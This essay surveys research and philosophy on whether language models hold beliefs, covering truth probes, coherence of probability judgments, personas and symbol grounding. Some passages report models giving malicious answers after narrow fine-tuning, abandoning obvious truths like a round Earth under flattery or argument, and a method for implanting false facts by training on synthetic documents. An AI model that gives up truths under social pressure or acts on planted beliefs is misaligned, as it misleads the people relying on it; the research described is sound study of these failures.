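An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round, and will say so offstage. Nothing in a language model's behaviour clearly corresponds to being offstage. Whatever it writes is in the voice of some character or author, and if asked to stop acting, it could simply produce a character who has stopped acting. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly say that prompting alone can't get outside the language game a model is playing.

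However, the characters a model plays should agree on most facts. The flat-earther, the astrologer and the Assistant should all answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. A network would waste capacity by storing that fact separately for each of them, so it may well store most facts once and adjust them only where a character would disagree. If it does, it should have some internal record of what is true that stays much the same when the character changes. People can't find out whether such a record exists by talking to the model, but they can look inside the network.

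### How a truth probe works, and how early probes failed

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of a network's activations and tries to work out one thing from them. To build a truth probe, researchers run thousands of true and false statements through the model. For each statement they save the list of numbers at the last word, in one of the later layers, because by then the network has processed the whole sentence. The probe gets these numbers without the text. In the simplest kind, it multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w* of its own, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

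*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,  P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the probe's weights until true statements score high and false ones low, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on statements about a subject left out of its training.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with this method in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on LLaMA, Meta's 33-billion-weight model. Their probes correctly classified 97% of statements about capital cities, though it helped that the training data included similar statements about cities. The probes were right on about 82% of statements about scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to the facts, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

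| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original facts. The actual scores are between the two, so the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but only weakly elsewhere. Adding negated statements about companies to the original training facts didn't help much.

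Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different method that doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. Their probe looks at a statement and its negation together. If it gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its loss is

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. But a probe gets the same low loss if it gives 0.99 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with one, whether or not the sentences are true. This is roughly what happened when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for positive sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, and it was right 57% of the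 time. In other runs, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

Better data can fix the problem with "not", but other properties are harder to separate from truth. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, but it also matches what textbooks say and what most people accept. A probe that detected agreement with textbooks would do as well as one that detected truth on any set of uncontroversial facts. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements that textbooks get wrong, and they can label only those where they already know about the error.

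### Four conditions on an internal belief

After these failures, the same two philosophers set out what a probe should look for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. Beliefs must be largely true if they are to explain why the model answers so well. It is fair to test a model on capital cities but not on the future of the economy, just as someone learning a stranger's language would start with whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy. A model can meet this condition and still have many false beliefs.

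Coherence means that the state respects logic and meaning. If the model strongly represents "Canberra is the capital" as true, it should represent "Canberra is not the capital" as false and treat "Australia's capital is Canberra" like the original. It should represent "Canberra is the capital and Proust was French" as true only if it represents both parts as true. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should still represent "the number is even or odd" as true. Coherence can't identify belief by itself, because a state that tracks what most people think can pass many of the same tests.

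Uniformity requires a model to use the same code for truth across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on chemistry. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A network could track truth differently for cities and chemistry, and would then have beliefs of a sort without a single code for them. An interpretationist might well object that the conditions shouldn't mention internal codes.

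The condition closest to the everyday idea of belief is that the model uses the state. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew can forecast well by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle says, but these forecasts aren't his uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may extract information that the network never uses. Researchers can test for use by changing the state and observing what the model does. If they push the activations for "Canberra is the capital" towards "false", the assistant should start to give worse directions to the parliament. However, it may not be clear what "worse" means, because a model that was trying to mislead the tourist would also need true beliefs, and damaging them might make it accidentally helpful.

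### What newer probes have found

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against these four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and coherence was moderate. Pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, so narrow training sets may partly explain the lack of uniformity in earlier work. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, the small components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Together, these findings make it much less likely than it seemed in 2023 that the assistant that says "Canberra" is just repeating a stock phrase.

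But truth directions can reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Shanahan, worked mainly with Gemma 3. They trained a probe on basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. Then they gave the model a short script in which a user announces opposite day and the assistant answers two questions wrongly. After that, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones. The probe seems to track something like which answer is expected in the conversation, and this matches the truth only while true answers are expected.

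The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training so that it would pick up a more stable signal. They then applied the probe while replaying two conversations, one in which an assistant comes to describe itself as conscious and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" It made little difference that another model had written the script. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

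One could say that the model changed its mind, as a credulous person might after a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes fit a model that is playing a role the conversation has suggested. Either way, the probe's direction doesn't mean "true" in every context, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses with the subject as a different code. The model would probably still represent "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true after the conversation about chakras, but it might not after a long conversation in which everyone assumes that the capital is Sydney.

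Role-play on instruction seems to have less effect on what a model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a test in which a model playing Charles Darwin is given false statements. Some were widely believed in about 1882, and others Darwin would already have recognised as false. A model that had really taken on Darwin's beliefs should represent the first kind as true and the second as false. Beckmann and Butlin report that, in research on historical roles by Sturgeon and colleagues, convincing performances left the models' representations of truth largely intact, as one would expect if the models were acting.

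The exception was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's whole character. In the original case, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this kind of training changes representations of truth more broadly. The sceptic is therefore partly right, because some of what a model represents as true depends on the character it has adopted. But a model that is only told to play Darwin still represents most of the same claims as true.

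### Who the believer would be

Even if a network contains something that meets the four conditions, it isn't obvious what has the belief. The philosopher David Chalmers asks this question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

The weights are a natural candidate for what has the beliefs, because they contain the information about Canberra, but they don't change during a conversation. If a user mentions that her sister lives there, the assistant can use this for the rest of the conversation, so a belief about the sister can't belong to the weights. Chalmers also objects that the same weights produce wildly different behaviour in different conversations, which no single set of beliefs would fit. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one server handles many conversations at once,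 and three successive replies to the same user may come from servers in New York, Texas and California.

The remaining candidate is what philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, which also continues when the company switches a conversation from one model to another. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another. In their example, Claude writes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude started the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit", and it then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead.

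The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. The network runs once for each token, and Birch argues that the transcript and the unchanging weights are too thin a link between one run and the next for anything to persist. On this view, the partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws directly on stored results from earlier ones. In a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens uses

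8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions = 64,000

separate channels of information. This is a good answer to the charge that the link is thin, but Birch could point to something they admit themselves. When a conversation moves to a new server, the software usually throws the stored results away and recomputes them from the transcript. Whatever the channels carry, the transcript and the weights are enough to recreate it.

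The believer could also be a persona. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch that the character can hold beliefs because it is a real pattern in the conversation, not something the user imagines. Beckmann and Butlin add evidence from inside the network. Long conversations about a model's own experience can move it away from the Assistant towards a character that says it is conscious, which they call Aura. They took a model in that state and shifted only its stored activations for its own earlier replies slightly back towards the Assistant. Before the edit, it answered "who are you?" by calling itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten. Afterwards, it called itself a language model every time.

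Researchers can find and adjust a persona's physical basis, but this doesn't make the persona a separate believer. *This Is So Claude! (2026)* objects that being able to turn a trait up or down doesn't show where one mind ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, the railway foreman whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and people usually consider him the same man before and after the accident. Aura likewise keeps access to everything the Assistant learned earlier in the conversation, including where the user's sister lives.

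Whether we count the Assistant and Aura as one believer or two makes little difference for the question about Canberra, which both would answer correctly. It matters more when they disagree. If the Assistant denies being conscious in one window and Aura claims to be conscious in another, either one believer is contradicting itself or two believers disagree.

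## How coherent and stable models' beliefs are when tested

A doctor who thinks a patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease should give roughly the same figure if asked again. She should be willing to order a cheap test but not a dangerous operation. She should raise her estimate if the blood results are bad, but not change it just because the patient's brother gets upset. If she did badly on all of this, the 15% would look less like a belief than something she happened to say. Researchers have tried similar tests on language models, which may give a different answer on every run.

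### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles argue over which of them is a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it judges which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. The experiments come from Hewitt and colleagues' research on GPT-4.

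Each case comes with 16 prompts. In three of them, the model estimates how likely something is, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing among five ranges. The other thirteen require a yes-or-no decision. One of these contains only the question of whether to screen the patient (or, in Werewolf, whether to vote against the player), and the other twelve add a rule for deciding, which takes one of three forms.

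| Screen if the probability is at least | Bet: points won if he is ill, against 1 lost if not | Cost of missing a sick patient, compared with testing a healthy one | Right choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | No |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | No |

The three rules in each row set the same threshold. Take the last row, and let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill. The bet wins 2 points with probability *p* and loses 1 point with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it gains

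2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 1/3. If missing a sick patient costs twice as much as testing a healthy one, not testing costs 2*p* on average and testing costs 1 − *p*, so testing is cheaper only if *p* is, again, more than 1/3. In general, a ratio of *r* to 1 gives a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). This assumes someone who cares only about the average result. A cautious person might turn down the bet at 40% without being at all confused about the odds.

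Smolin and Wilder don't treat any one of the 16 answers as the model's belief. They suppose that behind all of them is a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. For each yes-or-no prompt they use the formula

logit P(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*),

where *a* = 1 means that the model answers yes, and logit(*z*) = ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)] turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds. The constants α and β describe how a particular model responds to a particular prompt. Together they determine its threshold, since the model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α/β. The size of β determines how sharp that threshold is. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, the threshold is 1/3, and the model says yes 80% of the time when *z* is 0.5 and 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2. With α = 6.93 and β = 10, the threshold is the same, but those figures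 become 99.9% and 0.1%.

The formula requires β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief can never make a yes answer less likely. Without some such restriction, the exercise would show very little, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of answers.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on one set of cases and tested predictions on cases they had set aside. For each of these, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, for which guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and small models scored much lower. Replacing *z* with two numbers,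 or allowing a more flexible curve, made no real difference to the predictions.

A harder test was to predict a model's answers to one kind of rule, such as the bets, using only its answers to the other two kinds. This still worked well for the most capable models, even in a domain left out of the fitting. It worked much less well for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came closest to using the thresholds it was given.

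Asking a capable model for a probability is a good way to measure *z*. In the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86.

The probability a model gives can change as it reasons. For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models write five separate pieces of reasoning, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers for the same case depended on which reasoning it had already written. For example, a model might focus on the patient's age in one piece and his healthy blood pressure in another, and would then tend to give different probabilities. So the belief, if it is one, depends partly on the conversation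 as well as on the model's weights.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all these results and still deny that models have beliefs. They leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they tested only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence the way people do.

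Hospital risk calculators give the sceptic a good example. A program that calculated a 15% risk from the patient's age and weight, then applied each rule in the table, would score almost perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything about him. That program would be useless at Werewolf, however, while the language models gave similarly well-organised answers in all three domains, although nobody had programmed them to connect a bet with a vote or a screening test. This makes "belief" a more natural description of the models than of the calculator, but it doesn't show that they literally have beliefs.

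### Betting against one's own estimate

Models look far less consistent in earlier research. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each for its confidence on 366 questions from Metaculus, then gave it an imaginary $100 and a market price and told it to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market price implies 45% should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not. All but one of the models always backed the right side when betting on a fair coin at distorted odds, so most could do the task in principle.

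The models saw the market price only when they bet, which gave them a reason to revise their forecasts but generally not to switch sides. Someone who starts at 70% and moves part of the way towards a market price of 45% is still above 45%, and should make the same bet with less money. The exception is a model that defers to the market completely, which would have no reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, its choice would be arbitrary.

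In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models a search tool that always returned the right answer and told them to use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and method. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models gave useful estimates of their own confidence but kept answering questions they were unsure about, even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty.

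A third experiment tested whether models stick to their answers more often when they are more confident. The researchers told the model that each answer was wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is none, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Across all three experiments, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it acted on that confidence.

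These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they appear to, because the two groups count different things as success. Suppose a model accepts 2-to-1 bets only when it thinks the chance of winning is above 60%. If it estimates the chance at 50%, it will turn down the bet, even though that estimate makes the bet very attractive. Pal and colleagues would count this refusal as a mistake, but it would count as a success on Smolin and Wilder's main test, because anyone who knew *z* and the model's habits could have predicted it. The weaker models also did badly on Smolin and Wilder's harder test, which assumes the same habits for all three kinds of rule.

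Some real disagreement may remain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model for its time and still bet inconsistently. Smolin and Wilder tested different, mostly newer models without market prices, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from an easier task.

### What decisions reveal that stated probabilities leave out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information about the outcome that the model uses to make a decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and then diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model uses, those 20 should have the disease no more often than the other 80. If they have it more often, the model's decisions contain information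 that the stated probability left out.

The team ran this test on four diagnosis tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and asked for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of task and model failed, but the stronger models' failures were small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this pattern, and only one clearly violated it.

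Failures like these would be expected if every answer is a slightly inaccurate reading of the same belief, because a second answer would then add a little information to the first, as a second thermometer does. When Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all 16 answers at once, each decision by a capable model contained very little further information about the truth. The two papers, which share an author, are therefore largely consistent.

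A model can act consistently on its probabilities even if they break the rules of probability. Suppose a model says that half of all patients like this one exercise regularly, and that the chance of disease is 10% for those who do and 20% for those who don't. It is then committed to an overall figure of

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

If a model gives 25% when asked directly for a probability, but its other figures imply a different number, they can't all be right. It could still make every decision as someone who believed 25% would. Yamin and colleagues found that models' figures conflicted in this way much more than those of a simple statistical program. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this consistency test.

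Much of the incoherence in models' probability judgments seems to come from comparing answers across conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that probabilities from different conversations often fail basic requirements, such as adding up to 1, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* finds that models and people make similar systematic errors. It also finds that when either is asked the same question repeatedly, the answers vary most for events of middling probability and least for those that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

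### Changing an estimate when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule says how far a belief should move when evidence comes in, and the step from even odds to 75% after the rubber ball's high bounce follows it. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from the rule when they take in evidence in several ways. Some of these ways produced nearly Bayesian changes. In others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task than applying Bayes' rule exactly to the model's own probabilities.

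A rule of thumb can be more accurate than exact calculation when the probabilities a model starts from are wrong. For example, if a model treats a high bounce as nine times as likely from rubber, when it is really three times as likely, exact calculation takes it from 50% to 90% confidence in rubber. A rule of thumb that always moves less than exact calculation might stop at 78%, which is much closer to the correct 75%. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' starting probabilities are wrong. Their result is evidence against models being ideal reasoners, but not against their having beliefs, since people also use rules of thumb.

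### Talking models out of obvious truths

Revising a belief too easily is a different problem. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five facts that models ought to believe firmly: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tried to talk models out of each one, testing eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. They offered no evidence against the facts. In different prompts, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't really know anything, or exploited whatever the model had already conceded.

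Every model abandoned its position at least once, and the 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns, often under social pressure alone. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, it replied that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o said the same after an appeal to trust, then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted this sort of thing much better, and some refused to go on rather than agree. They were more vulnerable to philosophical arguments. The researchers argued that a model learns everything from data it can't check, therefore can't prove its own reasoning sound, and has no right to reject any claim, including 2 + 2 = 5. When a model still held out, they criticised its habits of argument until it gave in. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these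 facts as open to debate and withdrew them when they ran out of replies.

The experiment shows that models can fail in this way but not how often they do, because each conversation was repeated five times and a single failure was enough to count. A model could fail either by agreeing that the Earth is flat or by openly suspending judgement, which are rather different outcomes. A philosophy student may sincerely suspend judgement about arithmetic in a seminar and still use it to count her change afterwards. The experiment did not include a similar test for models, such as asking them to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago after they had agreed that the Earth was flat. If the route still assumed a round Earth, the model would have changed what it said but little else.

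There was no human comparison either. Most people would probably keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 and assume the argument was wrong, even if they couldn't find the mistake. But people also yield to social pressure. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to judge the length of a line. When everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, they gave a wrong answer too about a third of the time. Some explained afterwards that they had only been going along with the group.

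In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model silently picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it, as in twenty questions. The model's target tends to shift as the game goes on, whereas a person can normally remember what they picked. The shift likely happens because the model never writes its choice down, so each answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

### Implanting false facts

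A model's belief can collapse after a few turns of flattery, which raises the question of whether models hold any beliefs deeply. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Believe It or Not* by trying to make models believe false claims. They used 24 invented facts, ranging from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C).

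In their most successful method, they had a language model write tens of thousands of documents that took the false fact for granted, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried telling the model the fact in a carefully written prompt, and editing the weights directly to replace one fact with another.

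To find out whether the model had merely learned to repeat the claim, they gave it tasks that never mentioned the claim. These included writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the trained models and the prompted ones used the false facts in such tasks, except for some of the most absurd ones. Direct editing mostly failed. If beliefs are judged by whether they affect predictions, the belief about cakes does well, because it changes what the model predicts about a range of other things, although those predictions are worse than before.

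Under pressure, models trained on a false fact mostly kept it, while models given it in a prompt often gave it up. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models sometimes tried to convince the other model. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, making the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect. In one run, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two methods by training a model to absorb whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the beliefs under repeated push-back.

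A model defended a falsehood about cakes while others gave up the claim that the Earth is round, perhaps because they were pressed harder. The opponent in Slocum and colleagues' debates had only four turns and argued about the claim itself, whereas Sokol and colleagues had up to 20, built on each concession and demanded loyalty. The belief about cakes might well give way under that treatment too.

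Slocum and colleagues also applied standard truth probes to the models' internal activity. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct alternatives as false, in prompted models as well as trained ones. Because the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, a probe classifying a claim as true doesn't show that the belief will last. Using a smaller version of Llama, the researchers then built a stricter probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all of the invented news from after the model's training data ended. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

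The least plausible facts produced the most inconsistent results. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this would be an in-between case of belief, and such cases are common in people. Many students can recite that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, but still expect the heavier one to land first when they aren't thinking about physics.

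## Whether a model's words are connected to things in the world

Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and it applied the figure consistently to smart ovens, safety rules and maintenance bills. The model's belief seems to be false, whereas nobody would call a novelist's description of an invented planet false, even if it were just as consistent. For the belief to be false, the model's word "cake" has to be about actual cakes. Philosophers call whatever makes that connection "grounding", and they disagree about whether a system that learned from text can have it.

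### The dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, not just the meaning people give them. The marks in a book get their meaning from the minds of its writers and readers. Symbols that a program combines according to their shapes seem to get their meaning from people in the same way.

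Harnad gives the example of a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds only more Chinese characters, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad thinks a person who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese this way, as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts, because they already know a lot about the world. Learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary would be impossible, and Harnad says this is closer to the position of a computer that only manipulates symbols.

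A dictionary becomes useful once the reader knows some of its words from elsewhere. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) is about how many words that takes. Suppose a dictionary defines "lemon" as a sour yellow fruit, "sour" as tasting like a lemon, and "yellow" as having the colour of a lemon. A reader who knows the other words but not these three will only be led from one unknown word to another. If she has seen and tasted a lemon and knows its name, she can work out "sour" and "yellow" from their definitions. In general, the words she already knows are enough if every circle of definitions includes at least one of them. She can then learn the rest in an order where each definition uses only words she already knows.

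Harnad proposed that these first words get their meaning from the senses. A person forms internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on the retina, learns a detector for the features that lemons share and limes lack, and attaches the name "lemon" to that detector. The person can then use names like this one to define further words. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

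Language models are neural networks, but the early ones could detect features only in text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore restates Harnad's question for language models. A model turns "lemon" into a list of numbers, or vector, and computes further lists from it. These numbers seem to lead only to other numbers, just as the symbols in the dictionary lead only to other symbols.

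### Searle's room

Harnad's problem grew out of a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a book of rules for matching and combining Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out characters that a Chinese speaker would take for perfectly good answers. The argument goes roughly like this:

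1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. The man doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing this.
3. If he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. So carrying out the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer has nothing to understand Chinese with except the program, so it doesn't understand Chinese.

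According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), everybody agrees with step 2. Supporters of the "systems reply" reject step 3. They argue that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker does although none of her neurons do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, but Searle held that he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In 1990 Searle added a version aimed at neural networks, which do many calculations at once. As *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts, he imagined a gym full of people who each carry out some of the rules, and argued that neither the people nor the gym would understand Chinese. But anyone who accepts the systems reply for the room will probably accept it for the gym too.

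The room also makes the man's job look much easier than it would be. A model with 12 billion weights, like one version of Gemma 4, needs roughly 24 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, the man would take about 760 years to produce one token. Most people picture someone with a manual and a pile of cards, so their intuitions about what he would understand may not be reliable here.

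The "robot reply" rejects step 5. If engineers put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, it would have more than a program, because its symbols would have causes and effects in the outside world. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols he can't read. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* concludes from Searle's argument that anyone who thinks a system understands Chinese has to explain how, given that the part that handles the symbols doesn't. That seems a fair estimate of what the argument achieves, though it is less than Searle claimed.

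### The octopus and the coconut catapult

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aimed a similar thought experiment directly at language models in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers each islander in the other's place. Bender and Koller's argument can be set out in six steps:

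1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or signals, and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. The octopus observes only form.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal what is on the other side of that relation.
4. So the octopus never learns what the messages mean.
5. It will therefore fail eventually, when a good reply depends on things it has never encountered.
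6. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.

Critics reject different steps. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the argument depends on the view of meaning in step 1. On one rival view, the meaning of "lemon" is its relations to other words. On another, it is the word's role in inferences, such as from "this is a lemon" to "this is a fruit". The octopus could learn a good deal of meaning in either sense.

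As Rhee (2026) recounts in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject step 2 because the signals are words that people have already used to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière object to step 3, arguing that text carries information about the world that shaped it, as the weather station's log carries information about rain.

Only step 5 is a testable prediction. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when an islander asked for help building a coconut catapult or, later, making a weapon out of sticks because a bear was chasing her. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly. Current assistants rarely have trouble with them.

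This is strong evidence against step 5 as a prediction about language models, though the comparison isn't exact. The octopus had heard only two people's conversations, whereas a model's training text contains plenty about levers, rope and coconuts. Most leading models now also learn from pictures, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. The models of 2023 are a better test, because many of them were trained only on text.

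Good answers don't refute step 4, because someone can hold that the octopus replies perfectly and still means nothing by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch, and they expect readers to have the same intuition. But without the octopus's failures, the argument rests on intuition alone, as Searle's does. Some failures would also have proved little. If an islander asks which of the two coconuts at her feet is riper, the octopus can't tell her, but neither could the other islander, who understands English.

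### Five things people call grounding

People who argue about whether models have grounding often mean different things by the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding, which the word "lemon" can illustrate.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "lemon" to | Could a text-only model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Lemons themselves | Disputed |
| Sensorimotor | Internal records of a sour taste, a yellow skin, the squeeze of a hand | No |
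| Relational | Other words, such as "citrus", "lime" and "sour" | Yes |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation means by it | In part |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about lemons, such as an entry in a database | Yes |

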